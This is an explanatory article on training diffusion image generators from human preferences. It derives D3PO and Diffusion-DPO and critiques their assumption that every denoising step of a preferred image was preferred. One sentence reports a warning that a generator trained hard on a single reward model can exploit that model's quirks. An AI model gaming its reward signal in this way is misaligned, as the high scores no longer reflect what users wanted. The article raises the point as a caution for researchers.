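# Labelling every denoising step by the preference for the finished image

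## How is an image generator trained from preferences between finished images?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture by starting with random numbers and removing noise a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Imagen are well-known examples. They are first trained to imitate a large collection of captioned images, which is not quite the same as making the picture a user wanted. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, list wrong object counts and colours, blurry output and unwanted explicit content among the results. Developers therefore often add a second round of training, in which people choose between two finished pictures for the same prompt and the training procedure adjusts the network to make pictures like the chosen one more probable.

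*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind, D3PO (Direct Preference for Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization). People judge only the finished image, and D3PO applies their judgment to every denoising step that produced it.

### From noise to picture

The network learns on spoiled images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

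$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from 1 at $t=0$ to almost 0 at $t=T$, so $x_t$ goes from a clean image to nearly pure noise as $t$ increases. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, receives $x_t$, the index $t$ and (in a text-to-image model) the prompt $c$, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise actually added.

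Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian and then repeats one operation:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big),\qquad \mu_\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\Big)$$

with $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. In words: subtract a fraction of the predicted noise, rescale, and add fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every coordinate. Ho and colleagues leave out the fresh noise only at the very last step. The whole sequence $x_T, x_{T-1},\dots,x_0$ is the denoising chain. Any partly denoised state $x_t$ in it is a latent, and each random draw of $x_{t-1}$ given $x_t$ and the prompt is a step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues used 20, which means that their sampler skips most of the noise levels, and $x_{t-1}$ is then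 simply the next state in the shortened chain.

In Stable Diffusion, the chain runs on a compressed representation of the image, and a decoder turns the end result into pixels, as described in *HERO* (2024), a paper on training such models from human feedback. Yang and colleagues keep the decoder frozen during training, so $x_0$ can still stand for the finished image.

### Random and deterministic samplers

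The mixing equation has a second use. Solve it for $x_0$, put the network's estimate in place of the true noise, and the result is a one-shot guess, made at $x_t$, of the image in which the chain will end:

$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the predicted clean image. For a single coordinate with $x_t=0.9$, $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$ and a predicted noise of 0.6, it is $(0.9-0.866\times0.6)/0.5\approx0.76$. Near the start of the chain, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is small, dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ amplifies errors in the predicted noise. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, any such error is about ten times larger in the predicted image.

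Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, built a family of samplers (DDIM) on this guess. Each step goes to the predicted clean image and then part of the way back towards noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0(x_t)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)+\sigma_t z$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The network stays the same whatever $\sigma_t$ is, so the user may choose it, and Song and colleagues control it with a single dial, $\eta$. At $\eta=1$ the sampler is the random one of Ho and colleagues. At $\eta=0$ the last term vanishes and every step is deterministic.

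Deterministic samplers are popular because they need fewer steps. Song and colleagues tested samplers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are closer to real ones. With 20 steps, the distance was 6.84 for the deterministic sampler ($\eta=0$) and 18.36 for the random one ($\eta=1$). With 100 steps, the gap was much smaller, at 4.16 and 5.78. They also found that with the deterministic sampler, the starting noise $x_T$ alone determines the image's main features, even when the number of steps changes, while the random sampler produces very different images from the same $x_T$.

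Preference training by steps requires this randomness, though it is a nuisance for some other purposes. With $\eta=0$, a latent has exactly one continuation, so there are no alternatives from that latent to compare. A step with $\sigma_t=0$ also has no probability density that a loss could raise or lower. Yang and colleagues therefore set $\eta=1$. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromise, which is to train with a random sampler and then generate images with a deterministic one. In theory, the choice of sampler doesn't affect the distribution of finished images from the original model, but it can after fine-tuning.

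### From a choice to a loss

Suppose now that somebody has seen two outputs for the prompt $c$ and prefers one of them. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, supposes that each output $y$ has a hidden score $r(c,y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid c)=\frac{e^{r(c,y_1)}}{e^{r(c,y_1)}+e^{r(c,y_2)}}=\rho\big(r(c,y_1)-r(c,y_2)\big),\qquad \rho(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

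Only the difference counts. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 101.5 and 100.5.

The older way of using such data has two stages: fit a model of $r$ to many recorded choices, then use reinforcement learning to push the generator towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed for language models that one stage is enough. They start from the usual goal of the second stage, which is to maximise

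$$\mathbb E\,[r(c,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression $\pi_\theta(y\mid c)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible model for this goal has a known form, $\pi^*(y\mid c)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\,e^{r(c,y)/\beta}/Z(c)$, with $Z(c)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the same equation expresses the score through the model:

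$$r(c,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

$Z(c)$ is far too expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference of two scores, and since both outputs answer the same prompt, $Z(c)$ cancels. (It would not cancel if the two outputs had different conditions.) What remains is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ the dispreferred one, and the average runs over all recorded pairs:

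$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\rho\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

In an example with invented numbers and $\beta=0.1$, the reference model gives the preferred output a log-probability of −42 and the model in training gives it −40, so the first log-ratio is 2. For the dispreferred output, the log-probabilities are −44 and −45, so the second log-ratio is −1. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.3. Since $\rho(0.3)\approx0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574\approx0.55$. Before training, when the two models were identical, the loss was $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the model had moved by the same amount in the wrong direction, the difference would be −3 and the loss would be about 0.85.

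The gradient of this loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a larger weight when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the example, the weight is 0.43 when the order is right and 0.57 when it is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a language model can degenerate when trained without this weight.

With $\beta=1$, the same log-ratio difference of 3 would bring the loss down to 0.05, leaving little to gain from further training, so the model would stay near the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, the difference would have to reach 30 to give the same loss, so a small $\beta$ allows the model to move far from the reference. The reference model can also change during training. In their experiments with human judges, Yang and colleagues replaced it after every epoch (a round of sampling and training) with the model they had just trained.

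### Judges that stand in for people

Human comparisons are slow to collect. For one experiment on how well images match their prompts, Yang and colleagues had 16 people judge pairs from 4,000 prompts in each of ten epochs. Much of the research therefore uses reward models, which are networks that score an image for quality or for fit to the prompt. The image with the higher score in each pair is labelled as the preferred one.

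Four scoring models recur. ImageReward learned from human ratings of images together with their prompts. PickScore models human preference between generated images, and its scores lie in a narrow band around 20. HPSv2 also models human preference, but its typical scores are near 0.25. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear model on top of CLIP image embeddings, trained on 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10, according to *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023). All four are designed for finished images. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models do not apply directly to noisy latents.

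The scales differ so much that a gain of 0.3 is large on one and small on another. Sheng and colleagues give a sense of proportion. They trained a text-to-image model with ImageReward as the only source of reward, using a random sampler with $\eta=1$, and then scored its pictures with all four judges:

| Judge | Before training | After, deterministic sampler | After, random sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
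| ImageReward | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 20.69 | 20.89 | 20.94 |
| HPSv2 | 0.253 | 0.268 | 0.271 |
| LAION aesthetic | 5.38 | 5.64 | 5.72 |

Most of the gain remains after switching to a deterministic sampler. All four scores rose, although the training used only one. The pictures may be better, or the rise may partly reflect biases that the scoring models share. Lamba and colleagues warn that a generator trained heavily on one reward model's scores can exploit that model's quirks, so a high score from the reward model used in training is weaker evidence than a high score from another scoring model.

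The text-to-image models tested include Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a later and larger model of the same family. Yang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for most of their experiments, and Ren and colleagues also used it.

### One verdict for many steps

The DPO loss needs $\pi_\theta(y\mid c)$, the probability of the output. A language model can supply it, but a diffusion model cannot: countless chains could end in the same $x_0$, and the probability of the picture is an integral over all of them. *VGGRPO* (2026), which concerns video generation, states the way out that most of this research has taken since Black and colleagues. The probability of the finished result is intractable, yet that of each Gaussian step is exact:

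$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

A step therefore becomes more probable as the predicted mean moves closer to the point that the sampler drew. If that point lies at a squared distance of 4.0 from the reference model's mean and 3.6 from the trained model's, with $\sigma_t^2=0.1$, the log-ratio for the step is $(4.0-3.6)/0.2=2$, the same as for the preferred output in the worked pair.

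Black and colleagues therefore treat the chain as a sequence of decisions, as in reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt, the index $t$ and the latent $x_t$. The action is the choice of $x_{t-1}$, and the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. The action is itself the next latent, so nothing else is random. The reward is $r(x_0,c)$ at the end of the chain and zero at every earlier step. *GARDO* (2025) sets up flow models, a related family of generators, in the same way, since they can also run with a random sampler. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) also places the reward only at the last step.

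Yang and colleagues train on single denoising steps because they estimated that treating the whole chain as one output would take more than 100 GB of graphics memory, since the computation has to hold the gradients of all the steps at once. A loss on the whole chain would need only one verdict, because the log-probability of a chain is the sum over its steps (plus a term for the starting noise, which training does not change). A loss on single steps has to raise the probability of some steps and lower that of others, so it needs a verdict on each. But the human judge has compared only the finished images. If one of them lost because of a deformed hand, the comparison doesn't show whether the fault arose early or late in its chain, or which of its 20 steps, if any, were as good as those of the winner.

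## Where does D3PO assume that every step of a preferred image was preferred?

Yang and colleagues first derive a loss for one denoising step, the draw of $x_{T-1}$ from the starting noise $x_T$, without needing to know whether any other step was preferred. They then extend the loss to the remaining steps by assuming that every step of a preferred image was preferred. Diffusion-DPO, a related method, arrives at almost the same loss without stating any such assumption, so comparing the two derivations is a way to check whether D3PO needed it.

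### From the whole chain to one step

Yang and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, with chains in place of outputs. Each step has a hidden reward, and the probability that a judge prefers one chain to another depends on the difference between their summed rewards. To see what DPO would look like for chains, write

$$\Delta_t=\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}$$

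where $w$ marks the preferred chain and $l$ the dispreferred one. $\Delta_t$ is positive if training has raised the preferred chain's step more than the matching step of the other chain. The whole-chain loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{chain}}=-\log\rho\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big)$$

Yang and colleagues did not use this loss, which needs only one verdict per pair, because it takes too much memory. By their figures, a chain has 20 to 50 latents, and each takes about 6 GB of graphics memory even with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Twenty latents would take 120 GB, and the team worked with four 32 GB cards.

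This obstacle could be largely avoided. The sampler has already stored the latents, which stay fixed during the update, so the gradient of the whole-chain loss is a sum of per-step gradients, all multiplied by the same weight $\beta\,(1-\rho(\beta\sum_t\Delta_t))$. A program could compute that weight in a first pass that stores no gradients, then go through the steps one at a time. This would take longer but need little more memory than training on single steps.

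Yang and colleagues instead change the quantity in the comparison. In reinforcement learning, the action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. If the only reward is the score of the finished image, the $Q^*$ of a denoising step is the expected score of the images that can follow from the latent it leads to, with the best possible model doing the rest. They replace the sum of rewards by $Q^*$ at a single step, which gives a new preference probability:

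$$\tilde p(w\succ l)=\rho\big(Q^*(s^w,a^w)-Q^*(s^l,a^l)\big)$$

The judge, however, sees one finished image from each chain and not the average over all the images that might have followed. Proposition 2 in their paper bounds the resulting error. They suppose that the total reward after a given first step follows a normal distribution with mean $Q^*$ and variance $v$, and that $Q^*$ lies between $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$. With $\xi=e^{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}$, and $p^*$ for the probability computed from the actual rewards, the bound is

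$$|p^*-\tilde p|<\frac{(\xi^2+1)(e^{v}-1)}{16\,\xi\,\delta}\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta$$

If $Q^*$ has a range of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.039. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a bound of 1.1, which is no restriction because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

$v$ is probably large here, because it measures how much the finished images differ in score after the same first step, and Song and colleagues found that a random sampler produces very different images even from the same $x_T$. Yang and colleagues argue that $v$ approaches zero if $Q^*$ can be estimated with a small standard deviation, but estimating an average precisely does not make the individual images alike. They also expect the normality assumption to be easier to satisfy with more data, but adding pairs does not change the shape of the distribution of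 scores after a given step.

The proof also treats the mean of a ratio as the ratio of the means, which is false in general, and it writes Chebyshev's inequality with $t$ instead of $t^2$ in the denominator. Correcting only the exponent would raise the example's 0.039 to about 0.20.

The preference for the finished image can still be a useful label for the first step. If the image scores after two different first steps are normally distributed with equal variance, the step with the higher $Q^*$ wins more than half of the comparisons, however large the variance is. A larger variance makes the labels noisier, so training needs more pairs.

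### Why the first step has a fair label

Yang and colleagues draw one $x_T$ and start both chains from it. The two chains therefore have the same prompt and the same latent, and they part only when the sampler draws two different versions of $x_{T-1}$. In the experiment on deformed hands, they generated seven images from each starting noise. The loss for this step is

$$\mathcal L_T=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\rho(\beta\,\Delta_T)\big]$$

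D3PO raises the probability of the draw that led to the preferred image and lowers the probability of the other draw. The denoising steps after each draw are also random, so the preference between the finished images is a single noisy comparison of the two draws.

A loss on the first step alone needs no assumption about later steps, but Yang and colleagues object that it leaves most of the information in the chain unused. People cannot easily judge the later latents, so Yang and colleagues assume that if the judge prefers a "segment", their word for a stretch of the chain, then "any state-action pair of the segment is better than the other segment".

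Read literally, the sentence compares a single step with a whole chain. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) restates it as a comparison of steps with steps: all the steps of the preferred chain are superior to those of the other chain. The loss requires less than that, because it only ever compares steps with the same $t$:

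$$\mathcal L_t=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\rho(\beta\,\Delta_t)\big],\qquad t=T,\,T-1,\dots,1$$

D3PO's pseudocode applies the same label to every denoising step. It stores the preference between two images as $[1,-1]$ if the first won, $[-1,1]$ if the second won, and $[0,0]$ for a tie. This label has no time index, so the training loop multiplies the log-ratios by the same two numbers at every step from $t=T$ down to $t=1$.

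Yang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing poker and Go programs trained with a reward of $+1$ for every move of a won game and $-1$ for every move of a lost one. This precedent supports the labels better than it supports the assumption. A blunder in a won game also receives $+1$, but a blunder leads to a loss more often than a win, so its average label over many games is low. The reward on a move is a noisy observation of where such moves lead, and using it doesn't require assuming that each of the winner's moves was better than the loser's. Denoising also has less repetition than a board game. Latents are continuous and practically never recur, so any averaging has to come from the network giving similar outputs for similar latents.

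Yang and colleagues claim that this assumption lets them use the data $T$ times more efficiently. With their 20 steps, each human judgment produces 20 loss terms instead of one. But all 20 terms rely on the same judgment, so the gain is real only to the extent that this judgment is informative about each of the 20 steps.

From the second step onwards, the comparison is between steps that start from different latents. The $Q^*$ of a step depends on the latent it reaches, which in turn depends on the latent it started from. A good step from a poor latent can easily end at a worse latent than a poor step from a good one. The printed formula still takes its expectation over a single state $s_i$, as if both chains were still at the same latent, although the expression inside it contains two states, $s_i^w$ and $s_i^l$.

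### The missing normalising factor

A gap in the algebra has the same boundary. To connect $Q^*$ with the model, Yang and colleagues look for the policy that maximises the expected $Q^*$ in each state, minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The solution has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with a normalising factor that now belongs to the state:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\int \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}\,da$$

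Their Proposition 1 omits $Z(s)$ from this policy, and the proof in the appendix shows that the omission isn't merely for brevity. They call the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q^*/\beta}$ $\tilde\pi$, treat it as a probability distribution, and conclude that the best policy equals $\tilde\pi$ because the divergence between the two is then zero. But the product does not in general sum to one. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a latent has two continuations, equally likely under the reference model, with $Q^*$ of 1 and 0. The products are 1.36 and 0.50, which add up to 1.86, so they can't be a policy's probabilities. Dividing by 1.86 gives the actual optimum, 0.73 and 0.27. The version that Yang and colleagues published at CVPR 2024 has the same formula.

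*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), on removing unwanted content from image generators, gives the corresponding derivation for finished images in its appendix. That derivation divides by the normalizing factor $Z$ before comparing the two distributions, which leaves a term, $\log Z$, that does not depend on the model.

Solving the correct formula for $Q^*$ and subtracting the two chains gives

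$$Q^*(s^w,a^w)-Q^*(s^l,a^l)=\beta\,\Delta_t+\beta\big[\log Z(x_t^w)-\log Z(x_t^l)\big]$$

At the first step both latents are $x_T$, so the bracket is zero and omitting it does no harm, but it remains at every later step. The quantity $\beta\log Z(x_t)$ is a kind of average of $Q^*$ over the continuations of $x_t$, with extra weight on high values, so it is large for a promising latent. A loss that omits the bracket therefore gives the step credit for an advantage the chain already had.

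The example shows how this can reverse a label. Suppose the losing chain is at the latent whose continuations are worth 1 and 0, and the winning chain is at a latent whose continuations are worth 3 and 2. The winning chain takes its worse continuation and the losing chain its better one, so the winner still wins by 2 to 1. The optimal model would lower the probability of the winner's step from 0.5 to 0.27 and raise the loser's from 0.5 to 0.73. D3PO's loss instead raises the winner's and lowers the loser's. The missing bracket is $2.62-0.62=2$, which is how much more the winner's latent is worth than the loser's.

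Later work treats the factor as a real obstacle. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) points out that a factor of this kind rules out the simple cancellation of the original DPO, and offsets it with a value function. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, work with the advantage of a step, which is its $Q$ minus the average $Q$ of all steps from the same latent. They also define both quantities under the pretrained model, so that the target does not depend on a policy nobody has yet. Since $\log Z(x_t)$ appears in both $Q$ and the average, it cancels within each chain, whatever the other chain is doing. A new term takes its place:

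$$A(x_t,x_{t-1})=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)$$

The divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the pretrained one at that latent. When both chains are at the same latent, the two divergences are equal and cancel. Otherwise they leave a correction, which allows the model to move further from the pretrained one on latents of preferred images than on latents of dispreferred ones. This correction fixes the algebra, but Zhang and colleagues still apply the preference between the finished images at every $t$.

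### Diffusion-DPO: adding noise to labelled images

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) needs only pairs of finished images labelled with which one was preferred, not stored denoising chains, so it can use large existing collections. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 900,000 pairs for some 58,000 prompts.

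Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out the derivation. It begins with a reward for the whole chain, $R(c,x_{0:T})$, and with a penalty on the divergence between the chain distributions of the two models. The best model is then

$$\pi^*(x_{0:T}\mid c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,e^{R(c,x_{0:T})/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

There is one normalising factor for each prompt and none for single latents, so $Z(c)$ cancels as it does for language models, and the difficulty with $Z(s)$ never arises. The log-ratio of a chain is again a sum over its steps. The chains behind the two images are unknown, however, and the loss therefore contains an average over all chains that could have ended in them:

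$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E_{(x_0^w,\,x_0^l)}\left[\log\rho\Big(\beta\;\mathbb E_{\text{chains}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big]\Big)\right]$$

Nobody can compute this average directly, because the distribution of denoising chains that end in a given image has no closed form in general. Diffusion-DPO therefore approximates it with the forward process, which adds noise to the finished image by the mixing equation. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* marks this step as an approximation in its version of the derivation.

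A sum over $T$ steps is $T$ times the average over steps. The argument of the log-sigmoid (the function $\log\rho$) is therefore $\beta T\,\mathbb E_t[\Delta_t]$, where $\mathbb E_t$ is the average over a uniformly drawn $t$ and also over the added noise. The function $-\log\rho$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Hence

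$$-\log\rho\big(\beta T\;\mathbb E_t[\Delta_t]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E_t\big[-\log\rho(\beta T\,\Delta_t)\big]$$

The left side has one log-sigmoid for the pair, so the preference applies to the total. The right side has a separate log-sigmoid for each noise level, with the preferred image first in each, so the preference now applies at every level. *Linear-DPO* (2026) and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) both make the same change, moving the average over steps from inside the log-sigmoid to outside it.

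The last stage turns probabilities into prediction errors. For a Gaussian step, the log-probability depends on the error in the predicted noise. With

$$e_t(x_0)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

for the error of the trained model minus that of the reference model, the loss that Kang and colleagues give is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\rho\Big(-\beta T\,\omega_t\big(e_t(x_0^w)-e_t(x_0^l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

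where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level that implementations usually hold constant. In practice, the program takes a labelled pair, draws one $t$ at random, adds noise to both images and compares four prediction errors. The loss falls when the trained network becomes more accurate on the noised preferred image, relative to the reference, or less accurate on the other one.

Lai and colleagues' version adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to both images to reduce variance, so the two latents differ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0^w-x_0^l)$. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, that is a tenth of the distance between the finished images. The latents nearly coincide at the start of the chain and move apart towards its end, much as D3PO's chains do after starting from the same noise.

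### The same assumption, or an upper bound?

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes D3PO and Diffusion-DPO for applying the preference order of the finished images to every denoising step, although that order can change along the chain. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists the assumption of constant preferences among the key limitations of this approach, and says the two methods differ mainly in where the noisy latents come from. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes the Diffusion-DPO loss as a Bradley-Terry regression on the winner and the loser at the same timestep $t$, and that description fits D3PO's step losses equally well.

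This is a correct account of the loss but not quite fair to Diffusion-DPO's derivation, which never requires each step of the preferred image to be the better one. Jensen's inequality holds whatever the quality of the steps. If training makes $\Delta_t$ positive at every noise level, the sum is also positive and the model ranks the pair correctly. Satisfying the label at every step is therefore sufficient for the whole-chain loss but not necessary, so the method imposes a stricter condition than that loss requires.

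A chain of two steps with $\beta=1$ shows how far the bound can exceed the whole-chain loss. If $\Delta_1=\Delta_2=1$, the whole-chain loss is $-\log\rho(2)\approx0.13$, and the bound has the same value. If one step contributes 3 and the other −1, the sum is still 2 and the whole-chain loss is still 0.13, but the bound is the average of $-\log\rho(6)$ and $-\log\rho(-2)$, about 1.06. Nearly all of that comes from the negative step, so further training will push that step's contribution up, although the model already ranks the chains correctly. If that step of the preferred chain really was worse than its counterpart in the other chain, this pushes the model in the wrong direction.

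In general, the bound is exact only when all the $\Delta_t$ are equal. Minimising it therefore favours models in which every noise level contributes equally to the preference, which is the closest Diffusion-DPO comes to the assumption of Yang and colleagues. Actual contributions are not equal. Kang and colleagues divided the noise levels into ten intervals, drew 500 validation pairs for each, and measured the average size of $e_t$ in a model they had trained. The average varied between intervals and was small in the early, noisy steps. The derivation also replaces the true chains with the forward process before applying the bound, so the result is not strictly a bound on the original loss.

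The same defence applies to D3PO, which doesn't need the approximation because it stores its chains. If $\beta T$ in Jensen's inequality is set to the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used, with $T=20$, the average of their 20 step losses is an upper bound on a whole-chain loss with $\beta=0.005$. This derivation doesn't use Proposition 1, Proposition 2 or a factor $Z(s)$. The assumption about single steps is therefore only one way to justify D3PO's loss.

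The whole-chain loss would also have given every step in a chain the same sign. Before training, every $\Delta_t$ is zero and every log-sigmoid has the same slope, so the gradients of the whole-chain loss and the sum of the step losses point in the same direction. Both losses push up the likelihood of each step in the preferred chain and push down the likelihood of each step in the other. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* describes a similar case. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss becomes almost linear, and training reduces to gradient ascent on preferred images and descent on the others.

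For chains freshly sampled from the model, as in D3PO, this first update is sound on average. By the usual policy-gradient argument from reinforcement learning, the average update over many pairs points in the direction that most quickly raises the model's chance of beating its current version. Individual steps still get wrong labels, but these act as noise. An example is the earlier latent with continuations worth 3 and 2, when it is paired with the latent whose continuations are worth 1 and 0. Both of the first latent's continuations always win, so the update raises each of them half the time. Since their probabilities must sum to one, these increases cancel, and on average such pairs neither help nor hurt the model's choice between the two continuations.

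Once the model has moved away from the reference model, the losses weight the steps differently. In the whole-chain loss, all steps share one weight, which shrinks when the sum over steps becomes large. In the step losses, each step has its own weight, $1-\rho(\beta\Delta_t)$ for D3PO, which is largest where the model has moved furthest against the label. The steps with the largest weights are therefore likely to include mislabelled ones. In the experiments with human judges, Yang and colleagues replaced the reference model after every epoch, which reset every $\Delta_t$ to zero and so limited this effect, perhaps unintentionally. Diffusion-DPO usually trains on a fixed collection of images with a fixed reference model, so neither the argument from fresh samples nor the regular reset applies to it.

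The label also means something different when the latents come from noised images, as in Diffusion-DPO. D3PO raises the probability of each draw the sampler made, even a bad one that later steps corrected. Diffusion-DPO trains the network to recover the preferred image at every noise level, so a mistake can enter the training only if it left a trace in that image. For example, if an image was preferred for its composition despite a deformed hand, the composition is already visible in $x_t$ at low noise levels, and what the network still has to learn there includes the deformed hand.

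## How often does the whole-image label misjudge a single step?

A step of the preferred image can be worse than the matching step of the other image, in which case the whole-image label trains the model in the wrong direction at that step. The two papers that argue this most directly don't report how often it happens. In simple models of the denoising chain, the label misjudges a step between a quarter and nearly half of the time if that step determines no more than half of the final score. Labels this poor can still train a model because many of the errors cancel over a large number of pairs, but this depends on which model generated the images.

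### Winning on layout, losing on texture

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows two chains for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has the better layout, with a recognisable cat and dog in the right positions, but its details are worse. One of the cat's legs has merged with the dog's body.

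Ren and colleagues credit Liang and colleagues with showing that the early steps of a chain mostly settle the layout and the later ones the detailed texture. If so, the preferred chain won because of its early steps, and its late steps were worse than those of the other chain. D3PO would still raise the probability of every late step in the preferred chain and lower the probability of the cleaner late steps in the other. (A merged leg is arguably a fault of layout as much as of texture, so this pair doesn't settle when the fault arose.)

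Early steps can get the wrong label too. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* describes a winning image that has finer details than the losing image but matches the prompt less well. Heavy noise hides the details in the early steps, so the losing image's noisy latent may be the better one there.

Liang and colleagues say the rate of such conflicts is hard to measure because people would first have to annotate a set of images for aesthetics alone. The closest thing to a measurement is in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model*, which applies automatic scores to the finished images in Pick-a-Pic v1, a collection of human choices between generated images. Nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the image they beat. About 40% had a lower CLIP Score and about 40% had a lower VQAScore, which both measure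 how well an image matches its prompt. The winner scored at least as high as the loser on all three measures in only 101,573 of the 511,840 pairs with a winner, or about one in five.

So people often choose an image that is worse in some respect, or at least scores worse. But an aesthetic score that disagrees with people nearly half the time may be a poor measure of what they like. The scores also apply to finished images, and nobody has shown that the aesthetic score depends mainly on late steps or that the match to the prompt depends mainly on early ones. The figures make mislabelled steps plausible but don't show how common they are.

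### One finished image out of many

Ren and colleagues raise a different objection, which would hold even if good layout and good texture always went together. They judge a step by the expected score of the images that can follow it, and the finished image is only one sample of those.

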